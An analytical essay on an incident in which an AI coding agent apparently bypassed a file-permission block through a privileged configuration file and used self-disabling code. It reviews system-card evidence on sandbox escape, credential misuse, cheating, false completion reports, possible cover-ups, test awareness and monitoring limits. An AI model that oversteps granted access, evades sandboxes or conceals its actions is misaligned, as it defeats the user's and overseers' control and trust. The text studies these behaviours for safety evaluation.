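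But in all these tests, somebody had told the model to find or exploit weaknesses. AISI stresses that it had explicitly directed Mythos Preview to attack and given it network access. A competitor in a capture-the-flag exercise knows there is a flag to find. The permissions episode was apparently spontaneous, so the model had to work out for itself that a way around the restriction might exist and that skill at finding or exploiting weaknesses would help.

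Searching without knowing whether the search will succeed is partly an ability, and Anthropic had already measured something close to it. In one internal test, Carlini and colleagues had models look for the worst crash they could find in about a thousand open-source projects. Mythos Preview gained full control of the program's execution on ten fully patched targets, which Opus 4.6 never did.

The model's unprompted behaviour has less to do with capability than with *propensity*, which is how readily a model does something in given circumstances without being asked. Anthropic admits that its automated audits struggled to imitate the long sessions on networked computers in which this behaviour appeared, so real use could reveal something the tests had missed. If the episode really was spontaneous, this one case is enough to show that a model can use a skill unprompted in ordinary work, as well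 as when tests instruct it to.

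## New capability or expected result of tool access

One explanation for the permissions episode is that any capable agent with a command line would eventually escalate its permissions when something stopped it from finishing a task. Another is that earlier models had much the same tools and couldn't have done this, so the episode marks a new ability. Companies can prevent the next episode by tightening access if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, restrictions that held against one model may not hold against its successor.

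### Affordances

An *affordance* is an action that an agent's tools, access and environment make possible. For example, a ladder left against a wall lets anyone who can climb reach the roof. The ladder provides the affordance, climbing is a capability, and reaching the roof requires both.

A developer can know every tool an agent has without knowing everything the agent can do. For example, an agent with a text-editing tool may be able to expand its own permissions if the tool can edit a privileged configuration file. During training, Mythos Preview sometimes gained command-line access through a graphical interface that was meant to prevent it.

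Anthropic says a better-behaved model could still be riskier. Because Mythos Preview was unusually reliable, staff used it more widely than earlier models, often with greater affordances, and checked on it less often. Its skill and access therefore grew together, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which of them caused an incident.

### The argument from access

The case for calling the episode an expected result has four premises:

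1. The agent had a command line.
2. Its training had rewarded finished tasks.
3. A missing permission blocked the task.
4. Somebody had left a route around the block open.

If all four are true, the argument goes, a workaround was to be expected.

The model clearly had command-line access, since Claude Code exists to run commands and Anthropic mentions the model running some during the clean-up. That access explains how the workaround was possible, but not why it happened in this session, because almost every Claude Code session has a command line and very few contain anything like this episode.

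Anthropic has not published the scoring rules it used in training, but it has published findings from its review of the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning, in which each attempt at a task is one training episode. Software built on Claude Opus 4.6 summarised several hundred thousand transcripts from across training and rated how surprising or worrying each one was. Researchers then read the summaries and related transcripts.

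In about 0.2% of episodes, the software flagged the model for escalating its access after a block. The model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. In 300,000 episodes, those rates would mean roughly 600 escalations, 150 attempts to get around network restrictions and 30 successes. Prompting the model to avoid such escalation did not always work.

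These are percentages of all episodes, including many in which nothing blocked the model. The argument depends on the rate among blocked episodes, which must be higher. Anthropic does not give that rate, though it says attempts to get around the network limits were rare even where they could have worked and helped.

The rates show that the model did such things during training, but not that training taught it to. Anthropic tested this more directly by comparing the finished model with the *base model*, which has had pretraining but no further training. Its researchers cut transcripts off just before a trained version had misbehaved and had both models continue from there. If the base model had misbehaved just as often, the further training could hardly have been the cause.

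The finished model cheated on tasks and went beyond what the user wanted considerably more often than the base model did. It was modestly less likely to deceive or conceal, or to take destructive actions.

Working around the missing permission fits the premise about training fairly well. It is a typical overeager act, and something in the further training seems to have made such acts more likely. The code's self-disabling design is harder to explain this way, because concealment became slightly less common.

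But the comparison is rough because, as Anthropic points out, a base model has no settled way of behaving as a coding agent, and the transcripts may already have contained subtle misbehaviour for it to continue. The researchers got more direct evidence by searching the training data for key phrases and commands from particular kinds of misbehaviour. In some cases they found data that had reinforced very similar behaviour. Anthropic does not say whether permission workarounds were among those cases.

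Developers also want persistence. One of Anthropic's coding tests scores a model on whether it tries something different after an approach fails, and another counts abandoning a task at the first sign of difficulty as a failure. Although these are tests rather than training, they show the kind of worker developers are trying to build. Customers notice this persistence. Willison, in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (2026), wrote after two days with Fable 5 that it knows many tricks and will use almost any of them to reach its goal. He seems to mean this at least partly as praise, since he also credits the model with finding and fixing faults in his software.

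Being blocked does not by itself make an agent likely to use a forbidden workaround. In one simulated test, Anthropic started models partway through a task that was difficult to finish without side effects, under time pressure and with nobody to ask. The final Mythos Preview took destructive action in 0.3% of cases and was ineffective in another 0.5%. In the remaining 99.2%, it investigated the problem and took sensible steps without doing damage. The early version in the permissions episode may have done worse, and the test used another model to imitate the tools' responses.

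The premise that a route was "left open" is ambiguous. A route existed, because the model got through, but it could have been obvious to any user or a weakness that only a long and well-informed search would reveal. Anthropic reports an extended search, so the route was probably closer to the latter. A weaker model with the same rights might never have found it, in which case the episode depended on skill as well as access.

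"Expected" is ambiguous too. An insurer expects some houses to burn down every year without expecting any particular house to burn. Given the training rates and the large number of internal sessions, it was reasonable to expect some workarounds, but much harder to expect this one, with its privileged file and self-disabling code. Anthropic did not predict it, even with the training data. Its researchers saw loosely similar behaviour in training and were somewhat concerned, but they could not tell how that behaviour would carry over to real use.

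### The argument from skill

Someone who regards the episode as evidence of a new capability would start from different premises:

1. Older models had similar tools.
2. Their workarounds were cruder, or failed.
3. Greater skill turns the same disposition into larger effects.

Models before Mythos Preview had similar tools. Anthropic let its staff use each new snapshot in agentic coding tools, which could include auto mode, as soon as the usual tests suggested it was ready. But staff gave Mythos Preview more access and watched it less, so part of any difference in results may come from how they used it.

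There is little evidence that older models' workarounds were cruder. Anthropic writes that Mythos Preview's reckless or destructive actions were rarer than those of less capable models but tended to have more dramatic consequences. It does not compare the older models' workarounds with Mythos Preview's, many of which were also crude. In the bypass attempts that Anthropic's internal monitoring detected, the model never tried to be subtle and often failed. In training, only about one in five of its attempts to get around network limits succeeded. The permissions episode was therefore unusually skillful even for this model.

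Anthropic compares the model to a mountaineering guide to explain how greater skill can increase risk even if the model's disposition has not worsened. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs and those guides can take them to more dangerous and remote places. This added danger can outweigh the guide's greater care.

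If a new model acts recklessly a quarter as often as the old one, but each reckless act does ten times the damage, the expected damage is 2.5 times as great (0.25 × 10). Outsiders cannot do this calculation with real numbers, because Anthropic has published rates of misbehaviour but no comparable measure of the damage.

The comparison also depends on the model being at least as careful as its predecessors, and most test results support this. Mythos Preview cheated slightly less often than any earlier Claude model on coding problems with no honest solution, whether or not the instructions discouraged cheating. It also overstepped less than Opus 4.6 on graphical interface tasks that Anthropic had made impossible, such as forwarding an email that did not exist.

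Outside testers, however, saw worse behavior from Mythos Preview than from earlier models in two tests. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, found that early versions were more aggressive than Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 when told to pursue a single goal in a competitive setting. When testers gave the model a transcript in which it had already begun to sabotage its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue. Mythos Preview seems more careful than its predecessors in ordinary use, but less reliably so when someone has pushed it toward bad behavior.

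The guide comparison fits the model's overall risk better than the permissions episode. Mountains are dangerous whatever the guide does, and clients who hire a guide for a hard route have accepted some of the danger. In the permissions episode, as far as anyone outside Anthropic can tell, the model was doing routine work on some files. A closer comparison would be a guide who finds a path closed and leads the clients past the barrier by a track only an expert would find. The guide's expertise matters, but most people would object first to the guide ignoring the barrier.

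Anthropic's comparison also combines the two explanations. The harder climbs that people hire the experienced guide for correspond to the access and freedom that users gave the model, and the guide's ability to reach remote places corresponds to the model's skill. The comparison is therefore not really an argument that skill mattered more than access.

### Two precedents

A case from 2024 makes it difficult to call the general pattern new. OpenAI's *o1 system card*, from September of that year, describes a capture-the-flag challenge in which a bug in the test system stopped the target computer from starting. The model under test, an early version of o1-preview without its full safety training, could not connect to the target. It searched the network and found that a configuration error had exposed an administrative interface on the machine that hosted the test. It briefly tried to repair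 the target, then used the interface to get the answer directly.

The model crossed the boundary between the exercise and the infrastructure running it. OpenAI says its security did not rely on that boundary and that the system remained secure.

OpenAI called the behaviour benign and within the range of system administration and troubleshooting it expected of its models. It also said the case reflected key elements of power seeking and *instrumental convergence*, which worry safety researchers. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same useful things, such as resources and access. When the original goal proved impossible, the model gathered more resources and used them to reach the goal in an unexpected way.

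The case supports the view that the escalation was an expected result of tool access. The model had a command line, a bug blocked its task, and someone had left open a way around it. Using that opening took only modest skill. The model, o1-preview, was not a very skilled attacker, since it solved none of the college-level challenges in the same test, even with 12 attempts at each.

This case differs from the permissions episode in important ways, though. The o1 model was told to attack something, and OpenAI mentions no rule against using the host machine and no attempt by the model to hide what it had done. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that the finished o1 had not shown the *reward hacking* (scoring well by unintended means) that o1-preview had shown on these tasks. OpenAI may have fixed the configuration error, or the model may have changed.

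OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a case closer to the permissions episode. A user at OpenAI had asked GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model at the time, to keep a data-processing job running, but the job could not read the files it needed. The model searched for stored login credentials, found some, and used them to restart the job. This exceeded the user's authorisation, since nobody had allowed the model to look for those credentials or move them between machines.

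This behaviour was also apparently spontaneous and began with missing access. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to overeagerness and to reading instructions too permissively, so that the model treats an action as allowed unless somebody has clearly forbidden it. Since this model came from a different company, the pattern is unlikely to be peculiar to Anthropic's training. It may well be common to models trained to finish long tasks, although two companies are a small sample.

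### Weak controls and imperfect enforcement

Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher and co-author of the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that cases like these reveal weak access controls rather than misalignment. On Lee's podcast *AI Summer* in April 2026, he compared Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws to fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of random input until something breaks. Fuzzing tools caused similar alarm decades ago but eventually helped defenders more than attackers.

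By September, he was presenting his position as a compromise. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) place themselves between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They contrast their view with the most common one among AI safety researchers, that the summer's incidents are a crisis for alignment.

There are strong practical reasons to concentrate on access controls. An administrator can find a badly protected settings file, fix it and confirm that the fix works, perhaps in an afternoon. Nobody can inspect a model's disposition in that way. A properly protected file is also safe from a malicious employee or an ordinary virus, so the work is worth doing whatever one thinks about AI.

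Verma and Tkeshelashvili take the other side. They think the important question is what a capable model does when its constraints are imperfectly enforced, as some will be on almost any real computer. Suppose a temporary worker finds the payroll cabinet unlocked and reads everyone's salary. The employer would fix the lock but would also think again about the worker, and the open cabinet would be no excuse. Similarly, a file's owner uses permissions both to communicate a decision about access and to enforce it. A model that respects such decisions only when enforcement works will misbehave wherever enforcement fails.

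Both sides seem to be right about the fault they emphasise. Kapoor's position is hard to defend where it blames the controls rather than the model. A weak control explains how the model got through, but not why it spent a long time looking for a way to do so when it could have stopped and asked. Relying on controls also becomes harder as models improve, because a weakness that nobody could find last year may be easy to find now. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, researchers similarly told Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents.

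A model has to be able to recognise limits in order to respect them. During security tests by AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol took two actions outside the simulated network it had permission to attack. According to OpenAI, nobody had explicitly told the agents what they could and could not do with their open internet access, and AISI considers this a possible contributing cause. Anyone who blames the model in such a case has to argue that it should have inferred the boundary.

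A blocked file edit is a clearer sign of a limit than the absence of any instruction, even if the model cannot tell whether anyone intended the block. Unclear limits also cannot explain everything Mythos Preview did. Anthropic reports that early versions occasionally tried to get around an obstacle after Claude Code had explicitly warned them not to.

### Changing the tools or the model

To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to vary either the model or its tools and hold the other constant.

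| Comparison | Prediction if access explains workarounds | Prediction if skill explains them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, different tools | Broad access produces many workarounds and narrow access produces few | A skilled model finds workarounds even with narrow access |
| Same tools, different models | Old and new models get similar results | Newer models succeed more often and have larger effects |

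Anthropic has not published an experiment that gives the same model different tools, and the available evidence does not fit the simple version of either prediction. In Anthropic's monitoring, bypass attempts were most common when the model lacked access its task required, so less access led to more attempts within that range.

An agent works around its permissions only when it has too little access to do its task directly but enough to find another route. "Result of tool access" is therefore a slightly misleading description of the permissions episode, because the problem arose from a mismatch between the task and the agent's access. One remedy is to give the agent a proper way to request more access.

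Instructions are also part of an agent's environment, and they can change its behaviour even when the model and tools stay the same. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol's overstepping could be more pronounced when its standing instructions emphasised persistence.

The evidence is better on how different models behave with the same tools. In one study, Anthropic took internal coding sessions in which Opus 4.6 or a version of Mythos Preview had done something destructive, restarted them just before that point, and had both models choose the next action. Mythos Preview was destructive less often in both models' sessions, although the size of the difference depended heavily on which sessions the researchers used.

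OpenAI ran a similar comparison and got the opposite result. It started GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from the same points in internal coding sessions, with another model simulating the tools' responses. GPT-5.6 Sol more often did things that a reasonable user would not have anticipated and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval, though such actions remained rare. To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI had a model guess which of two sessions was genuine. The model chose the simulated one 42% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. OpenAI's monitoring of real internal use found an increase of similar size.

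In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) also reported a higher rate of detected cheating than for any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect this rate too.

Models with the same tools therefore behave quite differently, which is evidence against explaining workarounds by access alone. Skill alone cannot explain them either, because the more capable model misbehaved less in Anthropic's comparison but more in OpenAI's. The most plausible remaining factor is propensity, which training can increase or decrease. People who argue from access tend to underestimate its role by assuming that every agent will use any available workaround, while those who argue from skill tend to do so by assuming that propensity stays the same as ability grows.

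METR's results also illustrate how a model that is good at forbidden workarounds will look far more capable to anyone who checks only whether it finished the task. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers neither figure a robust measurement.

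An attempt like the one in the permissions episode was probably predictable in a model that training had made overeager and that lacked access it needed. Succeeding also took skill, but the o1 case suggests that a much weaker model can sometimes get past a limit if the weakness is easy enough to exploit. None of the published comparisons measured permission workarounds specifically.

Anthropic could run that comparison with a method it already uses. It could restart the session just before the search for workarounds, give Opus 4.6 and the early version of Mythos Preview identical rights, and run each a few hundred times, counting attempts separately from successes. If Opus 4.6 tried as often as Mythos Preview but usually failed, skill would better explain the difference in the original results. If it tried and succeeded as often, access would be the better explanation. If it usually stopped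 and asked the user for permission, the models would differ in their propensity to try workarounds.

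## How often it happens

A company that gives a model like Mythos Preview access to its computers needs to know how often to expect something like the permissions episode. Anthropic published several rates from its own staff's use, with upper limits ranging from one in ten thousand to one in a million. The rates are compatible because Anthropic counted different kinds of behaviour and used different denominators.

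### Propensity and denominators

A model's propensity for an action can be expressed as the probability that it takes that action unprompted in a given kind of situation. A model might rarely work around a file permission when a user is there to answer questions but do it far more often when working alone overnight, so it would have no single propensity for workarounds. Propensity covers attempts, whether or not they succeed. In its risk update, Anthropic estimates separately how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt is to get past the company's safeguards.

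Researchers estimate a model's propensity for a behaviour by dividing the number of times it occurred by the number of chances the model had. The result can vary greatly depending on what they count as a chance. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts where it thought Claude could have had an unintended internet connection, and found three incidents in which it did, or one in 47,000. After finding a fourth incident that this search had missed, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower because the second search covered far more transcripts.

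### The figures for internal use

For Mythos Preview, the Anthropic card contains these figures on use inside the company:

| What Anthropic counted | How often | Out of what |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get around restrictions | Under 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | Completions |
| Starting other agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Under 0.01% | Completions |
| Clearly dishonest behaviour | Under 0.0002% (1 in 500,000) | Completions |
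| Apparently knowing violations that the model then tried to conceal | Under 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | Interactions |
| Clear cover-ups | Under 1 in 1,000,000 | Claude Code transcripts |
| Significant incidents of all kinds | "A few dozen" | No denominator |

A completion is normally a single output from a model, such as a message or a request to run a command, while a transcript records a whole session. Anthropic does not define "interaction". In a sample of 465 Claude Code transcripts that it examined for another purpose, the model took about 2,700 turns, or roughly six per transcript. If each turn was one completion and no session contained more than one attempt, one attempt in 10,000 completions would be about one in 1,700 sessions. An agent that runs overnight produces far more than six completions, so the rate for such sessions could be much higher.

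The two figures for concealment do not conflict, because both are ceilings and a rate below one in a million is also below one in 100,000. They differ in what Anthropic counted. The higher ceiling covers cases in which early versions *appeared* to recognise an action as forbidden and then tried to hide it. The lower one covers only *clear* cover-ups that automated monitoring found in Claude Code. (Whether "cover-up" is the right word for the permissions episode is a separate question.)

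The lower ceiling also suggests that Anthropic screened more than a million transcripts. It would have needed that many to find even one clear case and still report a rate below one in a million, assuming it divided the number of cases by the number of transcripts.

The few dozen significant incidents include leaked material, wrongly terminated jobs and permission workarounds. If there were about 36 in the six weeks between the model's release to staff and the card's publication, Anthropic had nearly one a day. That rate may be the most useful number for someone who runs a company's computers, because it indicates how often people have to deal with the consequences.

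Anthropic reports more incidents than before, but the increase does not establish that the model was worse than its predecessors, because use also grew. The company attributes the increase mainly to wider use and, to a lesser extent, to "incrementally worse behavior" in the early versions. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement elsewhere in the card that the early versions were less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6.

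### Sessions where it could happen

In most sessions, the agent either already has the access it needs or can't reach a weak point that would let it work around its permissions. A rate across all sessions therefore depends on both how often the model had an opportunity and how likely it was to take it.

Suppose, as an illustration, that workarounds like the one in the permissions episode occur in one session in a million, and that one session in a thousand offers both a block and a way round it. Every workaround must come from those sessions, so the rate among them is

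(1 ÷ 1,000,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 1,000) = 1 ÷ 1,000.

A rate of one in a million sessions overall is thus one in a thousand among the sessions where a workaround could occur. If another company set up its permissions so badly that one session in ten offered a block and a way round it, the same model with the same propensity would produce a workaround in one session in 10,000, a hundred times the original rate.

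Nobody outside Anthropic knows what share of sessions offered the opportunity. Anthropic warns that cover-ups may be more frequent in other kinds of use, where the possibility of covering something up is more salient. The rate of one in a million may therefore not hold on a customer's own machines.

### The claim about the final version

Anthropic reports that it found no clear cover-up by the final version of Mythos Preview. How reassuring this is depends on how many sessions Anthropic checked, which the card does not state.

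If the true rate is *p* and the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing no case in *N* sessions is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Rates that put this chance below 5% are hard to reconcile with seeing none, so the 95% upper bound is the rate at which it equals 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*N* when *N* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

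Suppose Anthropic checked 300,000 sessions with the final version and found no cover-ups. The upper bound on the rate would be 3/300,000, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the ceiling Anthropic reports for the early versions. Even if the final version covered things up in one session in a million, Anthropic would have had about a 74% chance of seeing no case. To show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below one in a million, it would need about three million sessions without a case.

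The real uncertainty is greater, because sessions are not fully independent. An employee may run a hundred of them on one project with the same permissions, and Anthropic learns less from these than from a hundred sessions on different projects. Monitoring is also imperfect, and if it catches only half of all cover-ups, the upper bound doubles to 6/*N*. Monitoring is most likely to miss successful concealment, so it is only mildly comforting that none of the bypass attempts it detected were subtle.

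There is other evidence that the final version improved. Nearly all the significant incidents involved earlier versions. The automated audit, which consists of about 2,300 simulated investigations per model, found no case in which the final version did something seriously destructive and failed to disclose it, though the early version and Opus 4.6 had both done so. This is better evidence than the absence of cover-ups in internal use, because the auditors created opportunities for misbehaviour and older models sometimes took them.

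However, Anthropic writes that the final version still took reckless shortcuts in many lower-stakes settings. In their feedback, staff most often reported that it kept going when an obstacle should have made it wait for a person. Severe incidents seem to have become rarer, but the evidence is too limited to say that cover-ups stopped.

### Why tests before release missed it

During the 24-hour review, Anthropic kept the model out of agentic tools such as Claude Code and let only a small group test it. Specialists in alignment, security and the study of models' internal activity ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. In one, they gave the model a week of real prompts from the company's coding agents and monitored its behavior. In another, security staff pressed it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys, and it refused.

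The reviewers found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. They noticed that the model sometimes falsely reported completing steps, and that it was better than its predecessor at carrying out a hidden side task without a monitor flagging it. Anthropic later concluded that the review had not tested the model hard enough in long agentic sessions, and that the deadline had encouraged staff to concentrate on blatant failures. Restricting access also limited the review, because a few testers cannot reproduce the variety of work a whole company gives a model.

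Most reviews of this length would have missed the behaviour because of its rarity alone. By the rule of three, testers need about three million ordinary sessions for a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in a million. If every test gives a blocked agent a way round the block, 3,000 tests would be enough at the one-in-a-thousand rate from the earlier illustration. But testers had little reason to concentrate on that situation before they knew it was a problem.

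In the automated audit, an investigator model sets up a scenario, plays the user and often invents the output of the commands that the tested model runs. Anthropic found that the investigator struggles to fake very long transcripts convincingly. An invented computer also has only the weak points that somebody thinks to include, whereas a real one accumulates them over years. Anthropic has since let the investigator use real, isolated computers and start from records of actual sessions that went wrong, which it says improved coverage "somewhat".

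### Models that suspect a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better. To look for unspoken suspicion, Anthropic used an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in plain language. The verbalizer can invent details. Anthropic reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural suite, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test.

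This rate also depends on the unit counted. The 29% seems to refer to separate conversations, since 71.3% of those contained no unspoken suspicion. The rate per turn is the 7.6% given earlier. One investigation can include dozens of conversations, and more than half of investigations contained some suspicion, perhaps partly because the investigator sometimes discussed the test openly towards the end.

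Anthropic also checked whether the model's suspicion that it was being tested affected the results. In an early version of the model, researchers suppressed patterns of internal activity associated with being tested and ran the audit again. Misbehaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model helped users with more harmful requests. Deception increased only slightly, and even with the suppression the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without it. The 24-hour review had included a version of the audit with the same kind of suppression but still missed the worst behaviour. Suspicion probably made the test results look somewhat too good, but the tests seem to have missed what they did more because the behaviour was rare and long sessions are hard to fake.

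Outside testers also have trouble building simulations that models can't recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated AI company as research assistants. They measured how readily the models sabotaged safety research and whether the models could tell the simulation from real use. UK AISI says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found no sabotage by three Anthropic models, but that its safety scenarios remained somewhat recognisable. It adds that a sophisticated model might commit sabotage only when confident of success.

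Unnamed testers ran a similar exercise on an early version of Mythos Preview and also found no unprompted sabotage. The model mentioned that it might be in a test in 12% of those runs, compared with none for Opus 4.6 and 16% for Sonnet 4.6. The testers warned that models can probably recognise such tests without mentioning it, so their finding of no sabotage calls for caution.

### Tests of destructive action

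Anthropic's main concern about Mythos Preview was that the model might do something reckless to finish a user's task. The company built two new tests for this, both of which measure destructive acts such as deleting files or disrupting other people's work.

In the first, the simulated task under time pressure, the final Mythos Preview failed in 0.8% of cases, counting both destructive and ineffective responses as failures. Opus 4.5 failed in 25.0%, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of the card's charts. Anthropic's text gives no score for Opus 4.6 but describes Mythos Preview as a significant improvement over every earlier model on both kinds of failure.

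In the second comparison, Anthropic restarted real coding sessions just before a destructive act. Mythos Preview chose a destructive action 18% to 25% of the time, depending on which model's sessions Anthropic used, and Opus 4.6 did so 40% to 48% of the time. The comparison did not include Opus 4.5.

These percentages are high because every starting point had already led a model to do damage. They are more like the one in a thousand in the earlier illustration than the one in a million, because they measure how the model behaves once such a situation has arisen. Anthropic finds it somewhat reassuring that even from these starting points, neither model was destructive more than half the time.

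Neither test would necessarily have caught the permissions episode, because an agent could avoid every destructive act and still carefully edit a protected file.

### Later models in weakened sandboxes

Anthropic's more recent tests resemble the episode more closely because they give a model a barrier and a way past it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside it in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) puts the number of scenarios at more than 1,800. With 1,800 scenarios, the two newer models would differ by only about four cases, too few to rank them. Mythos 5 would have about 700 cases, so the improvement since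 then is real, at least in this test.

In November 2026, Anthropic published results from a second test of this kind in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026). The researchers gave models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside, and never told them that they could leave. Faisal describes more than 1,700 scenarios with 26 kinds of sandbox. The researchers counted reaching outside the sandbox separately from using what was there in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed.

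The two counts give very different impressions of the newest models. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios but misused what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic does not fully know why the newer models do better, though its researchers think that training on boundaries may have helped.

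Even within one test, a model's rate also depended heavily on a few sentences in the instructions that a user might or might not write. Faisal reports that removing deadlines and warnings about the cost of failure changed the rate of reaching outside by at most six percentage points. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. When the researchers named the type of sandbox and listed six rules about its limits, every model became at least 68% less likely to reach outside.

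Hacking tests can produce high rates too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%). AISI had told the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, switched off its cyber safeguards and left internet access open. The security company Red Sky Alliance reports a lower rate, with 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs (8%), some of them by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI describes its figure as a count rather than a rate.

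These percentages are not directly comparable with Anthropic's figures for internal use. Every sandbox scenario contains a weak barrier and a temptation, while most working sessions contain neither. The testers also ran the models without the safeguards that customers get, and they counted how often the models used outside material, whereas the internal figures count bypass attempts or cover-ups. The figures of 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and under 0.01% for Mythos Preview therefore don't show that Mythos 5.2 is hundreds of times worse. Comparing models within one test is reasonable because they all face the same scenarios. Predicting behavior in ordinary work from a test result would also require knowing what share of real sessions resemble the test, which Anthropic has not published.

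## Whether the self-deleting design was concealment

The model designed its code to disable itself after running. That alone doesn't prove concealment, because programmers often remove temporary code without hiding anything. Anthropic treats the permissions episode as a cover-up because of this design, but whether it was one depends on why the model designed the code that way, and the reason given in its comment is hard to dismiss.

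### Concealment and its neighbours

*Concealment* is an action that keeps others from finding out what someone did, and that is done at least partly for that purpose. It does not require a false statement, since a person can conceal something by burning a letter.

Tidying up can hide evidence of work without being meant to. A decorator who removes his dust sheets makes it harder to see which rooms he worked in, but he would remove them even if the owner had watched him all day.

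Failing to mention something leaves the evidence intact. If an employee breaks a cup, drops the pieces in the bin and says nothing, anyone who looks in the bin will know. The employee may hope that nobody looks, or may think a broken cup isn't worth mentioning.

The traditional definition of lying requires a statement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets it out, a liar tells another person something the liar believes to be false, intending the other person to believe it. Silence is therefore not a lie, although some philosophers use a broader definition that includes it. A true statement chosen to mislead is not a lie either. Philosophers call it a *palter*. In one standard example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend that week. She truthfully answers that he has been ill for two weeks, but she had a date with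 him the night before.

Deception, in the usual philosophical sense, means intentionally causing a false belief, so an attempt that fools nobody does not count. Concealment can work without producing any belief. The philosopher Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, discusses preventing people from acquiring true beliefs as a separate concept. A user who never wonders how an agent edited a file does not know the method but has no false belief about it.

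| | Effect on what others can find out | Aim at that effect | False statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying up | Sometimes | No | No |
| Failing to mention | Existing evidence stays in place | Sometimes | No |
| Concealment | Yes, if it works | Yes | Not required |
| Lying | Only if someone believes the lie | Yes | Yes, or at least one the speaker believes false |

Aims are harder to establish than effects, especially in a machine. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) summarises a test from Ward and colleagues that avoids questions about inner life. An agent acted in order to bring about an outcome if it would have acted differently had that outcome been guaranteed whatever it did. By this test, the decorator is not trying to hide which rooms he painted, because he would remove the sheets even if nobody could ever find out.

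### Two readings of the design

If the code erased itself rather than just disabling itself, the design could hide the workaround from a colleague who opened the configuration file, but not from anyone who read the session's transcript.

Transformer's statement that the model lied goes further than the evidence. The model wrote in a comment that the removal would keep later comparisons clean, which was true whether it meant to tidy up or to hide the change. At worst, the model used a true statement to mislead. It is also unclear who was meant to read the comment. If it was part of the code that deleted itself, it would have been deleted too, and only someone following the session would have seen it.

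On the innocent reading, the model treated the inserted code as temporary and removed it when the job was done. Once the code was in place, removing it was also safer than leaving it, because code left in a privileged file can keep running with rights it should not have. Anthropic's risk update raises this concern about a model that works around a security constraint and leaves a permanent vulnerability behind. But the model's stated reason was to keep comparisons clean, and Anthropic does not report that the model mentioned the danger.

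The deceptive reading is that the model expected someone to object to the change and made sure nobody would notice it. The word "sneaky" is weak support for this, because the model used it to describe how it gained permissions rather than how it cleaned up, and programmers often call a clever trick sneaky with some pride. Anthropic's main evidence that the model aimed to hide the change comes from the model's internal activity, which needs to be discussed separately.

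The model may also have been following a convention. Attack code often removes its own traces, and a model trained on a lot of it could reproduce that pattern regardless of the user or file involved. If so, it copied a concealment technique without aiming to hide the change from anyone in particular.

Several unpublished facts would help to decide between the innocent and deceptive readings:

| Missing fact | If the model was tidying | If the model was concealing |
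|---|---|---|
| What it told the user at the end | It explained the workaround | It left the workaround out or gave a false account |
| What else it removed | Temporary material of all kinds | Mainly traces of the workaround |
| What happened to its edits to the protected files | They appeared in the project's history like other work | It kept them out of the history |
| What it does when the user already knows about the workaround | It removes its code just as often | It removes its code less often |

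The model's final message to the user would probably be the best evidence of whether the design was concealment. If the message described the workaround in full, the case for concealment would be very weak, since people who hide something from a colleague don't usually tell them about it an hour later. Omitting the workaround would be weaker evidence for concealment than a full description would be against it, because an agent that has worked for hours leaves most of what it did out of its summary.

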